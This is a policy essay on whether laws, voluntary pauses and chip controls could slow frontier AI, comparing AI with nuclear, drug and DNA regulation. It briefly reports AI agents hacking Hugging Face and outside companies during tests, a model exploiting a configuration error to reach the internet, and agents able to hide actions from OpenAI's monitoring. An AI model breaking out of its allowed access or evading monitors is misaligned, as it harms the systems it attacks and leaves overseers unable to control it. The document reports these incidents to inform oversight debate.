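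Few companies compete at the top of AI development. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds four of them within 25 points of one another on Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, so the March 2026 scores of 1,503 for Anthropic and 1,481 for OpenAI imply that voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 53% of the time. They would prefer it about 61% of the time over the model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company with 1,424 points. A regulator would have few companies to watch, but the leaders are so evenly matched that any one of them could quickly fall behind if a rule applied only to it.

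Chips are the best candidate for a choke point, an input that every developer needs and few parties control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes several proposals to control chips much as governments control uranium. Chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, whereas data and algorithms are not physical or scarce in the same way. But chips give off no radiation, so a hidden stock of them would be harder for inspectors to detect than hidden uranium.

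Outsiders can also see less of AI development than the size of its data centres suggests. The 86 sites that Epoch AI tracks hold only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. A data centre's use is also less obvious than a nuclear power station's, because it can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of some of their most resource-intensive models or how long they trained them, according to Stanford HAI. AI companies, unlike the molecular biologists of 1974, can profit from their work without publishing it.

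### Copies, and training that needs less computing

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found in May that the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag was about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. For hacking skills, it was six to seven months in October 2026.

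The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. If the same is true of Epoch AI's average, open-weight models would be nearly eight months behind.

Even eight months is short compared with how long most rules last. If a rule froze the strongest closed models while open-weight developers kept their current pace, the open-weight models would reach the frozen level within months and could then pass it. Open-weight developers might not keep that pace, though, because some of them train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a method called distillation. Once the closed models stopped improving, these developers would have to make more of the advances themselves.

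No government can recall a model's weights after thousands of people have downloaded them. Encryption spread in much the same way once programmers had PGP. Open-weight models can already do harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

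Developers also need less computing each year to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations, and the model scored 126 on Epoch's index. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took about a fifth as many and scored 146. A rule that covered only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations would therefore have applied to GPT-4 but not to the more capable DeepSeek model. These figures are estimates, and distillation may account for some of the saving. But models that fit on consumer graphics chips show the same trend, matching the frontier within a year or less.

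Frontier developers have used these savings to build stronger models rather than smaller data centres. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Control over chips could therefore slow the leaders considerably, at least while the strongest models need the largest sites. It would do much less to stop other developers from reaching today's level a year or two later.

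### Profit and strategic demand

Unlike geoengineering, AI already makes money for the companies that develop it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's revenue at over $65 billion a year in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. They also think that open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that produced the company's growth. Competition from free models may eventually reduce profits, but for now the leading companies have a reason to fight regulation and enough money to do so.

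Companies made over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, so no government agency could stop AI developers by withholding grants, as NIH could with molecular biologists in the 1970s. But these companies do depend on investors and lenders. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. If a scandal or a court case scared lenders, data center construction could slow without any new law. However, Epoch AI's study of Anthropic in August found that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

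An accident could also change the politics. OpenAI paused some of its training after discovering in 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident alarmed many people, but nobody has linked it to harm on the scale of thalidomide. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump called the latest fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

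Strategic demand is probably the largest obstacle to lasting restraint. AI's many civilian uses may make it harder to give up than a weapon, because a country that gives up advanced AI might also lose ground in science and industry. Those uses are also why most of the scholars Hatz reviews don't call the competition between the United States and China an arms race. In one model Hatz describes, technology races are especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched, as the leading American developers are.

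Stronger AI models have better substitutes than the industry's claims suggest, at least in the short run. If a rule stopped developers from training them, people could go on using the current models and finding new uses for them. They would lose future improvements, which are harder to campaign for than a service they already have. AIDS patients could point to particular drugs that the FDA was holding back, but customers of AI companies might not know which improvements the rule had prevented.

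### AI research before any sale

The largest difference between AI and drugs is that a developer can use an AI model as soon as it works, to write code, run experiments and build the model's successor. A drug company earns nothing from a pill until an authority approves it for sale, and an unapproved pill doesn't help the company's chemists invent the next one. This difference affects which kinds of rule could slow AI.

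Anthropic published figures on this internal work in September 2026. It rated its research tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Anthropic's model, Claude, worked at AL4 on 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

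OpenAI announced the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

Both companies measured themselves. Anthropic based its index on internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used its own models to make the ratings. An AI company may want investors to think its models are powerful, or governments to take the risks seriously, and either motive could favour a high figure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) and warned that it is hard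 to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. It also said that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

A large share of AI-led work doesn't mean an equally large gain in speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, relates the two:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

S is how many times faster the whole project goes, p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the project would go 1.35 times as fast. If AI sped up 90% of the work, it would have to make that part 2.25 times as fast to double the project's speed. The calculation assumes that shares of work equal shares of time, which may not be true. But it fits Anthropic's August estimate, reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), that AI had made its research significantly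 faster but probably not twice as fast. It also fits a complaint from June, noted by The Decoder, that human code review had become the new bottleneck.

A rule on sales alone would not restrict developers' internal research. Suppose an authority took 14 months to approve a model, as the FDA did with a typical new drug in 2001. The developer could use the model in its own research during the review, and might have a much better one before the first went on sale. The public would see only the older model, so outsiders would know less about what the leading companies could do. The rule would still slow developers somewhat, because sales help to pay for chips and attract investors.

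A rule on training or internal use would affect the research itself. Since 1962, companies have needed the FDA's consent to test drugs in people, which is a closer parallel than pre-market approval. The recombinant DNA rules are closer still, because they governed what scientists did in their own laboratories. Those rules worked partly because scientists published their results and needed NIH grants, and neither is true of AI companies.

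Inspectors would need some other way to find out what developers do inside their data centres, and records of that work exist. In August, about 30,000 AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. The company says a monitor checks every action before the agent can take it, and that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. An outside inspector could learn far more from such records than from satellite images, but would still depend on the company to keep them complete.

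### How far AI could move while officials write a rule

Berg's group published its letter on recombinant DNA in July 1974, and NIH issued its Guidelines in June 1976, 23 months later. By the standards of regulation that was quick. Anthropic claimed in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months, measuring length by how long a skilled person would take. At that rate, 23 months would contain nearly six doublings:

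2^(23/4) ≈ 54

If AI systems could do one-hour tasks when the letter appeared, they would be able to do 54-hour tasks by the time the rules arrived. Changing the rules also takes time. NIH relaxed its Guidelines 18 months after the Falmouth meeting, which would be enough time for four and a half doublings, or about a 23-fold increase in task length.

Congress told the NRC in 2019 to write new licensing rules for reactors, and the agency finished Part 53 about seven years later. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would double 21 times in seven years, an increase of about two million times. One hour would become roughly a thousand years of one person's full-time work. A result this extreme shows that the trend can't be extended over the time an American agency may take to write a major rule, so officials who start such a rule cannot know what kind of system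 it will apply to.

The doubling time is disputed even over shorter periods. METR's estimates range from about three months to about seven, depending on which years they cover. Over 23 months, a three-month doubling time produces about 200-fold growth, while a seven-month doubling time produces about tenfold growth. METR also calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, and the strongest models had reached that level by the spring of 2026. A model that can do tasks 54 times as long also isn't necessarily 54 times as useful or dangerous.

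The comparison with 1974 leaves out that the most worrying experiments had stopped while scientists and officials worked out the rules. The long wait delayed researchers but didn't expose anyone to the hazards. If AI developers keep training models while officials draft a rule, a long wait exposes people to the hazards without delaying the developers. Whether slow rule-making is dangerous therefore depends on what developers are allowed to do in the meantime.

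Rules could also rely on measures that change more slowly than task length. The record for a single site's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which would mean about fivefold growth in 23 months. Instead of setting a fixed threshold, officials could apply a rule to the few largest sites, whatever their capacity. Tests of ability would be harder to build rules around. Stanford HAI reports that models now reach top scores within months on tests that researchers had expected to last for years. A developer asked to prove that its model is safe may have no settled test to pass, which was also a problem for geoengineering experiments. If officials kept changing the tests, developers would face changing requirements, as American utilities did.

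### What nuclear history can teach AI regulators

Policymakers compare AI to nuclear technology more often than to anything else. Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and reviewed 43 of them. She sorts them into four groups by subject: the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival states, international agreements, and domestic safety rules.

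Many of these works stress the differences between nuclear technology and AI. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, whereas private companies lead in AI. Software is harder to monitor than uranium and changes much faster. The bombing of Hiroshima gave governments a shared understanding of the danger of nuclear weapons, but they do not agree on the danger of AI.

Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful. Researchers can borrow concepts such as deterrence from nuclear history, learn from its failures, and use it to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. They can also learn from the differences. For example, many scholars have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Some of them turned to chips because they worked out why the agency's methods would fail with software. One study in the review concludes that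 verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying a nuclear one, provided that inspectors look at hardware and governments prepare the methods in advance.

Some of the warnings concern the features that make AI hardest to restrain. In 1946 the United States proposed to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union refused, and one scholar thinks it did so because the plan seemed designed to preserve the American lead. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after the two powers could destroy each other and saw a shared interest in limiting how many other countries had such weapons. China would probably object in the same way to a plan to restrict AI that kept the United States permanently ahead. Secrecy is no more promising. Soviet spies learned the main ideas of the American bomb programme despite strict security,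 and model weights are easier to steal than the factories needed to make a bomb.

The newest group of works, on domestic safety rules, is the most optimistic. Several recommend requiring AI developers to show that they keep risks below preset limits, as operators of nuclear plants do. The American record supports this as a way to prevent accidents, but also suggests that it can hold an industry back for decades if regulators keep changing what counts as proof.

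Hatz's review is better evidence of how scholars use the nuclear comparison than of whether their lessons are right. She included only works that make recommendations for AI, so the review might omit scholars who concluded that nuclear history has nothing to offer. She notes that nuclear history happened only once, and that AI may change faster than researchers can publish.

### Could ordinary regulation stall AI?

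Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote AI Impacts' case studies of resisted technologies, argued in 2023 that ordinary regulation could stall AI for decades. He was answering people who thought a long halt would require a worldwide police state or end in disaster. He suggested that someone in 1978 who learned that the United States would finish very few of its future reactors might have expected a war or an economic collapse. Instead, the nuclear power industry stalled while the rest of the economy kept growing.

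Heninger argues that most of an industry's advances come from one or a few cities, and that if regulation destroys such a cluster, it rarely reappears in another country. Countries that ignore international rules seldom attract the best researchers, so they mostly copy work done elsewhere. He points out that China's experimental molten salt and pebble-bed reactors follow American and German designs from the 1960s. He concludes that regulators can prevent a new technology more easily than they can stop an existing one from spreading. He notes that at several stages of the AI supply chain, only a few companies can do the most advanced work. He also expects algorithms to improve much more slowly during a long halt, because money and talent would move elsewhere.

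The evidence on concentration has held up well since 2023. The nuclear comparison is weaker, because slower growth in electricity demand would have ended most American reactor orders by the late 1970s even without regulation. Demand for AI is rising steeply, so regulation would have to cause much more of any slowdown. China has also become a stronger competitor in AI than Heninger's account of copying countries suggests, although its developers may owe some of their success to American models.

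One objection to Heninger is that AI pays off sooner than technologies such as nuclear power. A company can train a model and start selling it within a year, and might recover its costs a few years later, whereas a reactor can take a decade to build. Politicians who restrict AI would therefore give up benefits that voters could see before the next election. Heninger had already argued that officials can't easily tell the promises about AI from the hype about other technologies. His reply to the objection was that governments seemed to expect AI to be significant but not overwhelmingly advantageous, which made it about as tempting as some technologies that countries had turned down. Both points were fair in 2023, but they have less force now that AI companies report revenue in the tens of billions.

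Partial restraint might also reduce the danger less for AI than for nuclear power. The danger from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of reactors, so a country that builds half as many has about half the risk of an accident. A single very powerful AI system, however, might be enough to cause a global disaster. If so, restraint as effective as American nuclear licensing, which held back one country while others kept building, could leave most of the danger in place. It might still allow more time to make the most advanced system safer, but only if it slowed the leading developer.

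## Have AI rules and voluntary pauses slowed AI development so far?

Leading AI developers voluntarily held back parts of their work in the second half of 2026, usually for a few weeks at a time. The laws already in force mostly require companies to disclose their safety practices. Legislators have proposed much stricter laws, including a bill that would require permission to train a large model in the United States.

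### An FDA for AI

In 2017 the American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an FDA for algorithms, which would keep some of them off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. One newer proposal, *Certified Safe* (2024), would require developers of very large models to get approval before training them and again before releasing them. It also lists preparations governments should make before applying such a system.

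Daniel Carpenter argues that trusted approval supports demand for medicines, but in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell doubted that drug regulation would transfer easily to AI. A pill has a fixed formula, but a company can alter a model after approval and other firms can build products on it, so it is hard to say what the regulator has approved. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst harms, either. They thought regulators could overcome some of these problems by developing better tests and learning from other kinds of AI rules.

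The tests can be dangerous too. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google's Gemini hacked into three companies in May 2026 during a test of its hacking skills, and Meta's Muse hacked another company after a mistake in a test gave it internet access. An authority that ruled only on releases would have acted too late to prevent these attacks, and might even have ordered the tests. It would also need power over testing, as the FDA has over drug trials.

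In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which goes further than drug law. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause other advanced development until a new federal agency had written its rules. After the pause, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide).

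The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that the House version covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. The agency would need to adjust this threshold every year, as the bill requires, because models as capable as DeepSeek-V3.2 already fall below it. During the pause, nobody could train or modify a covered model, and companies could not deploy unreleased ones.

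The pause would end once the agency was fully staffed and had set its safety rules. NIH took 23 months to produce its recombinant DNA Guidelines, and the NRC took seven years on Part 53, so the pause could last for years. It would at least stop developers from moving ahead while officials wrote the rules. But it has no deadline, so people who wanted a permanent halt could prolong it by blocking funding for the agency's staff.

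Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass, and it did not leave committee that autumn. Sanders plans to revive it in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The new Congress will have Democratic majorities, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of models before release.

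Other proposals leave more of the burden of proof with the government. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a draft that would also give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. Anthropic privately offered Congress its own draft. It would apply only to companies that develop very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

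Anthropic's draft would require these companies to test their models and let registered outsiders evaluate them. The Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if there was an imminent danger that it would kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or do at least $1 billion in damage. No other part of the government could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. None of the incidents AI companies had disclosed by November reached Anthropic's threshold, though a judge would consider the risk of future harm as well as past damage. Drug companies faced a stricter system even before 1962, because they had to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug.

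On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a stronger law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including mandatory testing, outside evaluators inside each company and a limit on how fast AI may improve AI. Under his proposal, regulators could block training and internal use as well as releases. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that developers would at first have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work.

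That wait could slow internal research, which a rule on sales would miss. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the rule had applied to all three, the July model could not have helped with later ones until September or October, when the last was finishing its training. But the developer could still use older models, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody was using the new one under another name.

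### Laws that mainly require disclosure

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach of any AI law passed so far. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, but the EU has postponed some of the Act's other requirements. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also rely mainly on disclosure or audits.

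None of these laws requires a company to get permission before training a model. They resemble the reporting rules for gene therapy more than the licensing of reactors. The gene therapy rules worked badly at first because investigators didn't report most adverse events to NIH. AI companies have sometimes been slow to disclose incidents too. Google disclosed Gemini's May break-ins in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

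A company can also comply with a law without changing much of what it does. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate policy for its own decisions. He worries that a company acting in bad faith could easily game the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require.

Disclosure laws could still slow development indirectly, if a report alarmed customers or gave legislators a reason to act, but there is no sign yet that they have delayed a major model. The EU's enforcement powers were only a few months old at the end of November, so it is too early to tell how strictly the Commission will use them.

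### From the 2023 letter to the pauses of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer agreed. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later. Most of the signers were asking other people to stop, whereas Berg's group in 1974 had asked colleagues to join it in giving up experiments that some of its own members wanted to do.

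In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. He was not neutral, since his own company would have had to stop work. Still, the value of a moratorium does depend on what people can learn while it lasts. The recombinant DNA rules delayed some of the experiments that later showed the danger was small, and a halt to all training could similarly keep safety researchers from studying stronger models.

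By September 2026 Amodei wanted developers to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Employees of AI companies were making a similar appeal in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed his call, though neither he nor they proposed a full stop. Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed.

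OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training by then. In August OpenAI halted one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until the end of the month. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days.

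OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. Shelving a release keeps a model from the public but doesn't by itself stop the company from using it or training the next one.

Anthropic then announced the longest delay. On 30 November it postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that no incident caused the delay, and that the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, and is moving more than 100 technical staff into safety and security work.

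The company has also adopted a short version of Amodei's waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on future ones. Its last three unreleased models arrived a month or two apart, so it would still have plenty of time to use each one to develop later models. Amodei calls the measure an experiment and says the wait may become longer.

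| Halt | Who stopped | What stopped | How long | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Every laboratory known to be in the field | Two types of experiment | Seven months | Other scientists, through published results |
| Open letter, 2023 | No leading developer | Nothing | The letter asked for six months | Nobody needed to |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | One company | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | Mainly OpenAI |
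| Anthropic, from November 2026 | One company | The start of pretraining for its next models | At least six weeks | Anthropic, with outside evaluators who see part of its work |

The 1974 scientists all stopped the same experiments at the same time, so nobody who complied fell behind a rival. In 2026 each company chose for itself what to stop and when. The day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is therefore a real sacrifice for Anthropic, but a competitor could soon do the work that Anthropic has put off.

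Spending commitments could make longer pauses harder. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. It would have to pay for this capacity even if it paused training, though it could use some of it to serve customers. Investors did not seem alarmed by the six-week delay, although other factors may have affected the share price. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares, first sold to the public on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement.

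### Who can verify a pause

AI companies can profit from work they never publish, so a company that says it has paused must either ask its rivals to trust it or let outsiders check. Amodei's September essay proposed evaluators with the same access as employees, like the government supervisors who work alongside staff at some banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI later did too.

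Outsiders have already found problems that the public would not otherwise have known about. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research discovered that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they reported this in October.

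METR also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reason is sensible if the aim is to slow the field, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's business secrets, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

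This assessment was separate from the work of the embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September. Mowshowitz thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given embedded evaluators the same full access as employees, because both companies have intellectual property to protect. If he is right, evaluators may be able to confirm that a training run has not started, but could miss research that prepares for one.

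The White House accord, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September, does not solve this problem. It recommends outside evaluators, but it is voluntary and unenforceable. It also sets no date or level of ability at which development must stop, so it is hard to see how it could have slowed anyone by November.

OpenAI proposed more specific limits on 30 November. It wants developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to show that their safeguards are good enough before crossing each one. The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A shared threshold would remove the disadvantage OpenAI complains it suffered when it paused alone in September.

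However, OpenAI's measure of progress would make the thresholds hard to enforce. The company suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that these scores are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss gains from letting a model reason step by step. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, and that the company has left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

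### Restrictions on chips and data centres

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. These controls withhold an input from foreign developers, unlike the encryption controls of the 1990s, which tried to withhold a product that foreign companies could make themselves. The chip controls are meant to slow China but not American developers, so they could fully succeed without slowing the development of the world's most advanced models.

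Chinese developers seem to have suffered from a shortage of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has only a small fraction of the computing capacity of the largest American sites. But the gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller. Amodei, who supports the controls, estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead.

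The controls may have slowed Chinese companies even though the gap is small, since without them those companies might have caught up or taken the lead. But the companies also learned from American models and found ways to train with less computing, and they might have trailed by several months anyway. Washington has changed the controls several times, and Nvidia at first sold China modified chips that stayed within the limits, so there is no single date for comparing progress before and after. The controls have clearly restricted China's computing capacity, but the evidence doesn't show how many months they delayed Chinese AI.

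Congress may tighten them before the end of the year, according to Crowell & Moring. American voters have also begun to restrict data centres at home, passing more than 40 ballot measures in November, mostly out of concern about energy, water and other local effects. Developers can often build elsewhere, just as Maniatis moved his cloning work when Cambridge halted it. The measures will therefore slow AI only if enough places adopt them to cause a shortage of sites.

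### Whether progress has slowed

Epoch AI's capabilities index showed no slowdown up to September 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rise of about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024. The 2023 letter calling for a pause and the laws passed since then therefore had no visible effect on the most advanced models, although nobody knows how fast the index would have risen without them.

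METR found that Anthropic's scores on the company's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause this, and guesses that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. A limit on chips might therefore slow the leading companies less than it would have a few years ago, though their researchers still need computing power for experiments.

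These figures are uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the increase falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index may also exaggerate the gain because it relies on tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But even the lower estimate does not indicate that the field was slowing before the autumn.

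The index can't yet show what the autumn pauses did. OpenAI began releasing Astra before its September pause, and Anthropic's delayed models will not start pretraining until January 2027. The pauses are also short compared with the normal unevenness of progress, since new models raise the record in irregular jumps. At 14 points a year, the index rises by 0.4 points in 11 days and 1.6 points in six weeks. If Anthropic lost six weeks of progress over a year, or about 11.5%, its pace would fall from 1.9 to about 1.7 times the old rate, a change well within METR's margin of error.

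Anthropic could lose less than six weeks, because its researchers can keep improving their methods before pretraining begins, which may make the January run more efficient. It could lose more if the staff it has moved to safety work would have contributed a lot to the next model.

A public index has another weakness as a test of slowing. Anthropic is holding back new frontier models from general release, so its public scores could level off even if its research continues at full speed. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's evidence of acceleration also depends on unreleased models, and that progress looks much steadier without them. Measuring the pauses will therefore require companies' internal scores and the date each model finished training.
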